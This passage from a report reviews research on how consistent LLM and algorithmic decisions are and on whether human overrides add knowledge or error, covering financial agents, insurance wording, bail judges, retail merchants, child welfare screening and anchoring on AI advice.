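The test closest to operational work is in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026). It used agents, which are language models that can use software tools to look things up and take actions. The agents had to escalate, dismiss or investigate 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions, and repair, escalate or quarantine 50 invented faults in financial data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave newer models the same financial data three times and asked for a yes-or-no conclusion. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested "decision models", which return a choice and its probability rather than written text.

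| Task | Runs per case | Share of cases with the same decision in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction alerts (six agents) | 3 or 8 | 68–100% |
| Faults in financial data (five agents) | 3 or 8 | 64–94% |
| Conclusions from financial data (Opus, Sol and Terra) | 3 | 70–85% |
| 1,273 medical questions (decision models) | 3 | 92–100% |

An agent can also reach the same decision each time but take different actions. On the data faults, one agent reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case it chose quarantine all three times but called the tool for alerting a person only once. The agreement figures may also be too high, because the software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the agent's answer.

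Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, found much greater variation when they gave two small language models 50 clinical tasks, five times each. At an ordinary temperature, the larger model placed at least one order, such as a test or prescription, in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, some runs produced no order. The model passed only 18% of its runs, so no hospital should use it. More worryingly, in 22 of the 43 tasks the benchmark recorded the same failure every time, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed the variation.

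The decision models were the most repeatable, perhaps because they only had to pick an option. Their probabilities still varied between runs, which matters if an organisation acts whenever the probability is above a fixed threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, about 3% of one decision model's verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once in five runs. All of these verdicts had an average probability within 10 percentage points of the 50% cut-off.

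### Wording in insurance disputes

American judges have begun to ask language models what ordinary people mean by words in contracts. One case depended on whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an injury on a trampoline that he had set into the ground. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether such advice depends on how the question is worded. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, with nine versions of each question. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes". Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement.

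The models gave the same verdict for all nine versions of a scenario in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This is less serious than it sounds, because some versions contained double negatives that also confuse people, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the most developed of them, gave the same verdict for at least eight versions in 68 of the 138 scenarios. The study has no human benchmark for this test, since the people who had judged the scenarios earlier did not see all nine versions. A follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to wording but still didn't match people's judgements well.

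In a dispute, each side can try different wordings until it gets the answer it wants. An airline could do the same when requesting a near gate if the system accepts free text.

Three models passed the simplest test of consistency, but only because they gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. The facts of each scenario made no difference to the result.

### Experts and models on disability support

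In Poland, boards of experts decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care because of a limited ability to live independently. A positive decision can give the family substantial resources. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave invented cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models. Each expert assessed ten cases, while the models assessed two versions of every case, three times each. Both the experts and the models rated the person's functioning from 1 to 5, then decided whether the person needed the care.

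Wodziński and colleagues changed irrelevant details of the cases. In some they put the person's difficulties at the start of the description instead of spreading them out, and in others they attached a photograph of someone who looked unhappy. Neither change significantly affected the experts or the models, but the samples were small, and the researchers accept that the changes may have been too subtle.

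The "inconsistency" in the paper's title is that ratings of functioning had no significant relationship with the number of people who got support, among either experts or models. This is separate from whether repeated runs agree. The comparison appears to use each assessor's totals, so it doesn't show that any assessor refused support to one person and gave it to another whom they had rated as more able.

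Physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings of functioning, but physicians granted support to an average of 3.67 people and psychologists to 5.35. In interviews, most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models' average was 3.57, and most of them defined the phrase much as the physicians did. If a board relied on such a model, its decisions might become more uniform, but only because more of them would follow the narrower interpretation of the law that most physicians held.

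### When equally accurate models disagree

Trained classifiers have a less visible source of variation. Suppose two models each predict correctly whether 90 of 100 flights will be late. They agree on every flight if they are wrong about the same ten, but disagree on 20 if their errors don't overlap. The airport can't choose between them on accuracy, yet its choice determines what happens to those 20 flights. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models *predictive multiplicity*. Retraining a model on newer data can have the same effect as switching to another one.

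When a person makes the final decision, such arbitrary differences may or may not affect it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions decisions and built another in the same way using two years. On other applications from the more recent year, the models ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 87% and 88% of the time, respectively. Yet they gave different scores, from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the new applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw.

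Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The data rule out an average effect larger than about one percentage point, but they don't rule out an effect that applicants would care about. When only 4% of applicants get in, one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

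Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers paid little attention to the score or used it but discounted small differences. Larger gaps between the scores did not have consistently larger effects, which fits the first explanation slightly better. If that explanation is right, the result does little to support the case for consistent algorithms, because a score that officers mostly ignore can't make their decisions more consistent.

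The officers were experienced and also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score only as a rough guide to where to look. A fixed cut-off would make it harder to compensate for the variation. At the hospital in the health-cost study, for example, a retrained model could have moved patients across the automatic cut-off before any doctor considered them.

### How to measure consistency

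An organisation can test a system's consistency by submitting each of its own old cases several times, under normal working conditions, and counting how often two runs of the same case disagree. Counting the cases where every run agrees is less useful, because that share falls as the number of runs rises. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. The probability that three runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, but for eight runs it is only 43%. The probability that any two runs disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, however many runs there are.

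Staff can alter cases in ways that should make no difference, such as reversing the order of the sentences or replacing one airline's name with another's, and submit the altered versions. They can test stability by rerunning a fixed set of cases after every update.

Where evaluators can check the answers, they also have to separate consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) does this for medical cases. If a system gives the same answer every time in 90% of cases but is right every time in only 70%, it gives the same wrong answer every time in 20% of cases.

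These figures mean little without a human comparison, in which several staff judge the same cases separately, with the same information. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing one person in such a group with the model and checking whether the group's agreement changes. In the paper's tests, a language model could pass for another person when rating films, but not when assessing a set of political claims.

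*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among three human examiners with agreement among three leading language models in grading 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the examiners scored 0.36 and the models 0.77. Almost the whole gap came from three answers that reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, a situation the grading rules didn't cover. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without those three answers, agreement was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

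Candidates would have good reason to prefer the models, since a candidate's marks would depend less on who graded them. But none of the 26 models in a larger test consistently marked the three answers as the strict examiner had, so with a panel of models the Bar Council would have seen little sign that its rules had a gap.

### What survives of the argument from consistency

The argument from consistency still holds when the adviser is a formula or a classifier that nobody has retrained. A language model, however, brings back some of the noise that an algorithm was supposed to remove. In the earlier airport example, the noise-free algorithm had a mean squared error of 36, against 53 for the staff. A language model with the same bias would do better than the staff only if its noise stayed below about 4.1 minutes (the square root of 53 − 36), so its advantage has to be measured rather than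 assumed.

AI systems may often be more consistent than human experts. Two runs of the newer models in the financial-data study disagreed 12–20% of the time. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which two committees at a scientific conference reviewed the same 166 papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a model doesn't have to be perfectly repeatable to vary less than experts do.

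Running the model several times and taking the majority answer reduces the noise further. Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority answer from 50 runs. But majority voting reduces only the differences between runs. If the wording leads the model to favour one side, it will still do so, and the majority can be wrong. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), majority voting over ten runs increased accuracy in only 14 of 64 tests.

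The claim that an algorithm treats everyone equally is harder to defend. Two tenants with the same arrears and the same history may get different recommendations because one wrote a longer letter. A housing association that wants to prevent this could use the language model only to fill in a fixed form from each letter, and leave the recommendation to a formula. Dawes proposed a similar division of labour for experts. The association could check the form against the letter, and if repeated runs fill in the form differently, someone has good reason to read the letter.

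## Whether human overrides add knowledge or error

Whether overrides help overall depends on how often the system is wrong and how well staff can tell when it is. People who defend overrides usually point to a case where someone spotted a mistake in the system's advice. Dawes warned that people remember those cases better than the ones where they overruled good advice.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system chooses between two options, such as repairing a pump or leaving it in service, and both kinds of error cost the same. An override repairs an error if the system was wrong and creates one if the system was right. If a reviewer makes *N* overrides with precision *p*, then *Np* errors disappear and *N*(1 − *p*) new ones appear:

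change in errors = *N*(1 − *p*) − *Np* = *N*(1 − 2*p*)

Errors therefore fall only if override precision is above one half. Unequal costs would move this threshold.

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them change wrong answers, which is hard to achieve when the system is accurate. Suppose the system errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 60% of its errors and 5% of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 30 errors (60% of 50) but introduces 47.5 new ones (5% of 950), so the total rises from 50 to 67.5. The total rises because the system gives 19 times as many correct answers as wrong ones, while the reviewer is only 12 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one.

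The same reviewer does more harm as the system improves:

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors repaired | Errors created | Errors after review | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 | 57% |
| 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 11% |

If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct answers, review helps when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. A reviewer who overrides 60% of errors and 5% of correct answers therefore helps only if the system is wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases. If the system becomes more accurate than that, the same reviewer could start to make results worse without having become less skilled. In practice the reviewer might adapt. To break even with a system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer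 who still overrode 60% of errors would have to cut mistaken overrides from 5% of correct answers to about 3.2%.

The threshold is higher when there are more than two options. A terminal manager may be right that gate 4 is a bad choice and then pick another bad gate. If only half of the manager's justified overrides lead to a good gate, override precision has to be above two thirds.

Overrides can reflect real knowledge and still do harm on average. Random overrides would have a precision equal to the system's error rate, which is 5% when it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer's precision is much higher, at 39%. The 77.5 cases the reviewer wants to change include 30 of the 50 errors, so they deserve a second check, even though making every change would add more errors than it removed.

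Measuring a manager's precision also takes many overrides. A manager who was right in 12 of 20 overrides may just have been lucky, because a manager with a true precision of 50% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. An airport would need roughly 150 overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true precision of 60% from one of 50%.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

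Calculating override precision requires knowing whether the system was right, and selective labels often make that impossible. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around this problem for bail decisions.

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points score recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The outcome studied was misconduct before the end of the case, meaning a missed court appearance or a new arrest. By law, judges could consider only the risk of such misconduct.

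A judge may override the score just because they are more lenient than its designers, without disagreeing about which defendants are riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 84.5% of defendants, for example, the researchers compared those decisions with releasing the 84.5% who had the lowest risk scores.

However, judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers used evidence from lenient judges, since the court's rota assigned cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, and their cases show roughly what happens when everyone in that group goes free. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct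 rate among the people released, then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

For the 84.5% with the lowest scores, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who released the same share of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 16% would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Repeating the calculation with other cut-offs gave a benchmark for every judge.

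On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the abstract of Angelova and colleagues' 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The other figures come from the 2023 working paper.

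The evidence that the average judge did harm is strong, since the 2.4-point estimate has a standard error of only 0.5. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, because the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. The researchers also estimate that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges released. That 1.2-point gap is not much larger than the one-point standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

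The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violence, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities than the others. These findings weigh against the possible objection that the judges cared mainly about something other than a low misconduct rate, such as violent crime or racial fairness.

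### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar values on its inputs. To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's decisions from those inputs, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the original algorithm. The weaker judges, like most of Goldberg's psychologists, did worse than the model of their decisions, but the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that they made good use of information the algorithm didn't have.

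A survey of 28 of the judges suggests what that information was. When deciding whether to require money bail, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors, chiefly race. Court records show that the weaker judges were also less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose files noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

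The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. A fixed score removes this kind of variation, known as occasion noise.

Much of the better judges' success remains unexplained. They lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, but a model that included private details from the case files accounted for almost none of this reduction. The judges may also have prevented misconduct as well as predicting it. They were 9.3 points more likely than the weaker judges to set drug and alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions reduce misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from what they did after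 deciding to release someone. The groups are also approximate, because the "better" group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of its members may therefore have done worse too.

Still, the differences between judges lasted. A judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. This supports Meehl's advice to assess experts by their record of exceptions. An organisation would have little else to assess them by, because years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Only a background in police work did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

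These judges had little chance to learn anything that was not in the file. They usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video link and lasted less than five minutes. A terminal manager who can telephone the ground crew has access to more information.

### Merchants and stock

Retailers can measure the value of overrides more directly, by their effect on profit. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a chain that sells replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased profits for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products.

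This pattern makes sense. A part that has been on sale for ten years has a long sales record, which a model can use better than a person can. A new part has almost no record, so a merchant who knows which cars are becoming popular can add useful information.

A later experiment at a car-parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that human adjustments increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. Here the merchants changed the sales forecast that went into the stocking algorithm, which then calculated what to stock. The gains were again larger for products with less sales history, and also for those with high margins or large suppliers. According to the paper's appendix, the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and only 521 of the products were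 in their growth stage.

A plausible explanation for the reversal is that merchants know useful things about demand but are poor at turning them into stocking decisions. When they change the forecast, they use that knowledge and leave the calculation to the algorithm. Laboratory evidence supports this explanation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes eight experiments by Flicker (2025) on a method that takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for bias and calculates the order from it. The method did better than both the managers' own orders and an algorithm working alone. But the two retail experiments may have differed in other ways, so they don't prove that the reversal came from where merchants intervened.

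Forecasts also need a different test from yes-or-no decisions, because an adjustment can go in the right direction and still make the forecast less accurate. If a system predicts sales of 100 and the shop sells 120, raising the forecast helps only if the new figure is below 140, since anything higher is further from 120 than the original was.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which people adjusted a system's forecasts. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Reductions usually helped, especially large ones, while increases were more likely to make forecasts worse. This may be because people have solid grounds for a large cut, such as the loss of a customer, but raise forecasts partly because they hope to sell more. If so, an organisation might ask for better evidence before accepting an increase.

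People may also fail to notice when their private information matters. In three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), described in the same introduction, people tended to mix their own prediction and the algorithm's in fixed proportions. Suppose a shop manager always takes the midpoint. On an ordinary day, the system predicts 100 sales and the manager has a vague feeling that it will be 120. The final forecast is 110, which is too far from the system's prediction because the feeling has no predictive value. On the day of a football match that the system doesn't know about, it still predicts 100. The manager correctly expects 200 but settles on 150, which is too close to the system's prediction. Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced this tendency, presumably because it helped them see what the algorithm was missing.

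### Knowing the staff

A manager may have useful information about colleagues as well as cases. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested an algorithm that assigned cases to legal analysts, a job that team leaders had previously done. The cases concern companies accused of breaking environmental rules, and they expire if the agency takes too long. OEFA randomly chose whether each analyst received cases from a manager or from the algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) analysed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*.

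Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm did. Fines and appeals did not differ significantly, so careless work does not seem to explain why the managers' cases moved faster. The managers had given complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm's assignments did not follow that pattern.

The trial compared managers with one algorithm in unusual conditions. OEFA had hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog, and 34 of the 104 analysts in the original plan had not yet been hired when the algorithm drew up its lists, so it could hardly match cases to their skills. The algorithm also evened out workloads, which may have reduced output by giving slower analysts as much to do as faster ones. A better version could include each analyst's experience and past speed. Other things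 the managers knew, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, would be harder to record.

OEFA also added suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases. The dates raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mainly where managers had assigned the cases. The experiment did not test letting managers change assignments proposed by the algorithm.

Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode software that recommended where to move workers, according to Business Insider reporting summarised in BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. The managers complained that the software took people away from urgent work and ignored differences in what individual workers were good at. The Peruvian results make the second complaint credible.

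But the managers also wanted to keep enough workers to protect the productivity of their own areas. A manager who wants ten workers rather than eight may know that the area needs ten, or may just worry that a shortage there would look bad. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a fuller account by the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that internal documents mentioned overstaffing and "hidden" hours. Amazon disputed the report's premise, saying that the software was still in a limited trial, that managers made the final decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. Neither account includes results showing whether the managers or the software used staff better.

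### Advice that is hard to follow

People sometimes override a recommendation that is correct in theory but awkward in practice. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied Alibaba warehouses where an algorithm selects the box and packing order for workers to use. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average.

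The researchers distinguish overrides by workers who have information that leads to a better solution from overrides by workers who can't or don't want to carry out a complicated instruction exactly. For example, an algorithm that tries to fill every box as tightly as possible may propose an arrangement that is hard to reproduce, so the worker tries it, gives up and uses a larger box.

Van Mieghem and colleagues trained a model to predict when workers would change boxes, instead of stopping them from doing so. A new algorithm then adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% for the targeted packages, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The workers' overrides contained useful information even when an individual override slowed them down. Managers who looked only at packing times would have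 concluded that workers should follow the instructions more strictly.

### Hiring and child welfare

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, where turnover is high. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red groups, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Introducing the test led to hires who stayed about 15% longer.

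Managers who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner than those of other managers who faced similar applicants. This suggests that the exceptions did not reflect good private information. However, the firms did not assign managers at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the result, and length of stay is only one measure of a good employee. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat frequent exceptions as a sign of insight. In the bail study, by contrast, how often judges made overrides was unrelated to their skill. An organisation therefore can't rely on the number of overrides alone to find the people who make good ones.

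Research on child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to human judgement. Staff there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. A tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault that had made the tool display some incorrect scores. The researchers could later calculate what the scores should have been.

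Call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score than when it displayed a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override its recommendation. They hadn't been told which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and could presumably see that some scores didn't fit. These scores were wrong because of faults in the calculation, so the result doesn't show that screeners could spot a bias built into a score that was working as intended. In the American hospitals that used health costs as a proxy for illness, doctors corrected little of that kind of error.

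*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined the same tool over four years. If the county had followed the scores mechanically, the disparity in investigation rates between reports about Black and White children would have been 20%. With the workers' decisions, it was 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for things the tool couldn't consider.

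A smaller disparity doesn't necessarily mean that workers chose the right families, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed. Accuracy is also hard to define because the tool predicts whether a child will later be removed from home, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions and may differ from whether the child was in danger. A worker who departs from the score could predict removals less accurately and still protect children better.

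### A test for knowledge that the algorithm lacks

Comparing a person's error rate with an algorithm's can hide useful expertise, because the person may have information that the algorithm lacks but use the rest of the evidence badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a direct statistical test for this extra information.

The test pairs cases that have the same recorded inputs, so the algorithm treats them identically. If the expert has no other relevant information, any difference between the expert's predictions for a pair is unrelated to the outcomes. Swapping the predictions within pairs should then not reduce their accuracy on average.

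The researchers pick about half of the pairs at random, swap the expert's two predictions within each, and calculate the total error. They repeat this many times. If the swapped predictions are almost always worse than the real ones, the expert probably knows something that isn't in the inputs.

Suppose a company finds 20 pairs of pumps with identical readings. In each pair, an engineer had predicted that one pump would fail and the other would not, and exactly one did fail. An engineer with no other information would have a 50% chance of naming the right pump in each pair, and would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. A score that high would be good evidence that the engineer had noticed something missing from the readings, such as a smell of burning.

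Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions to admit or discharge emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. A standard screening score can be used to make the same decision, and it was arguably more accurate than the doctors. They still found evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information the score lacked. Replacing the doctors with the score might reduce errors, but it would lose that information. A method that combined the two could do better than either.

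The test is hard to apply when a system has many inputs, because exact matches are rare. Researchers then have to pair cases that are merely similar, and the expert may be responding to a recorded difference between them. With few pairs, the test can easily miss real expertise. The expert's decision can also change the outcome. When a doctor admits a patient, for example, the patient receives treatment that could prevent the problem the doctor foresaw. Passing the test does not justify unrestricted overrides either, since the reviewer who raised the errors from 50 to 67.5 would pass it easily with enough cases.

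Knowing that staff have extra information is more useful if the organisation can tell when they have it. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on loans, also described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in which human evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The benefit was much larger when evaluators overrode the algorithm because of inconsistencies in its output. Another person can check an inconsistency, unlike a general feeling that an applicant is trustworthy.

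### When nobody can score the outcome

Overrides are easier to study in bail, retail and hiring because staff make many similar decisions, the organisation records what happens next, and people broadly agree on what counts as a good result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that missed court appearances are much easier to measure than the legal correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages. Even for bail, they find only limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

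Some operational decisions are easy to score. An airport can record whether a flight left its gate late and compare the result with forecasts made with and without the planner's changes. Other decisions have no outcome that shows whether the override was right. A shipyard planner may override the schedule to keep a promise to a ferry operator, even if the system accurately estimated how long each job would take. Counting that override as a mistake because it delayed another ship would assume that the promise did not matter. Override precision can be calculated only after someone decides what the system should have recommended.

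A measurable outcome may still be the wrong one for judging overrides. Kesavan and colleagues found that changes in forecast accuracy need not lead to changes in profit. A merchant could make forecasts less accurate on average and still help the business, for example by preventing a shortage of a few valuable parts. An audit that scored only forecast accuracy would discourage this useful adjustment.

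Overrides can also make it impossible to tell whether they were right. If an engineer overrides a system and replaces a pump, nobody learns whether the old pump would have failed. According to one of the Amazon documents quoted by Business Insider, the company couldn't really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. That is true if managers override it whenever they disagree, but enforcing it everywhere would make it equally hard to measure the managers' judgement. A company could instead ask managers to record the changes they want to make, then choose at random which ones to carry out. Comparing the results would show whether the proposed changes helped, though a random choice would be unacceptable where following bad advice could injure someone.

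## Whether people still judge for themselves once they have seen the advice

The break-even calculation for overrides assumed fixed rates: a reviewer catches 60% of the system's errors and overrides 5% of its correct answers. But reviewers usually see the recommendation before they decide, and seeing it can change their judgement. If this happens often enough, they end up repeating the system's answers instead of checking them.

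Advice can influence people's own judgement in several ways. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Automation bias* leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because no alarm went off. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice despite good evidence that it would do better. A recommendation can also change who is blamed for a bad outcome, which gives people a reason to follow it even if they disagree.

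### Judging before and after the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested anchoring on 150 members of the public in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI system also gave a rating, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed their answer. The others saw the AI's rating before giving their judgement.

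| Result | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct in the case where the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had seen a wrong rating were much less accurate, even though it was no longer on the screen when they gave their own judgement. But people who had seen a correct rating did better than those who judged alone, so anchoring can help when the system is usually right.

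Judging first gave little protection. Of the 74 people who did so, 49 were right about the third case before they saw the AI's rating and only 32 afterwards. That is 43.2%, against 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in an earlier experiment that Agudo and colleagues cite, about carbohydrates in meals, people who judged first followed the AI's wrong advice less often and were more accurate.

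Few people adopted the AI's mistake outright. In the third case, 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium", which neither the AI nor the witnesses supported. In a second experiment with clearer statements and a scale from 0 to 100, people who read evidence of innocence put the probability of guilt at 18 on average. Those who had first seen the AI wrongly suggest guilt were swayed by it and put the probability at 28, but they still leaned clearly towards innocence.

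The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and reportedly depart from it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest automation bias but don't prove it, because high-risk prisoners could still reoffend far more often than others, and officials may have no better way to tell who will.

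### Monitors who miss the largest errors

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that people changed estimates a great deal but often changed the wrong ones, whereas anchoring would lead them to change too little. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. They had nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimates unchanged and allowed the other 184 to adjust them.

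Participants showed little sign of algorithm aversion. They chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. By contrast, a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Sele and Chugunova discuss, found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The Zurich participants knew the model's average error but received no feedback, so they never saw its error for a particular pupil. Seeing an algorithm make a mistake may put people off more than knowing its average error does.

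Participants who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept the estimates. They rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who had to accept the estimates.

The researchers classed the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others, so they targeted the large errors slightly less well than if they had chosen estimates at random. When they made an adjustment, they changed the large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the smaller ones by 11.3.

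However, the participants had only the facts that the model had already used. A model is badly wrong about a pupil who is unlike others with the same profile, and the participants could not identify such pupils from the profile alone. An engineer who can smell burning has information that the system may lack. The experiment therefore shows only that authority to correct a system achieves little when the person monitoring it has no additional information. The overall loss of accuracy was also small, at 0.6 percentiles.

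### Cadets and civilians

Training might help people resist bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

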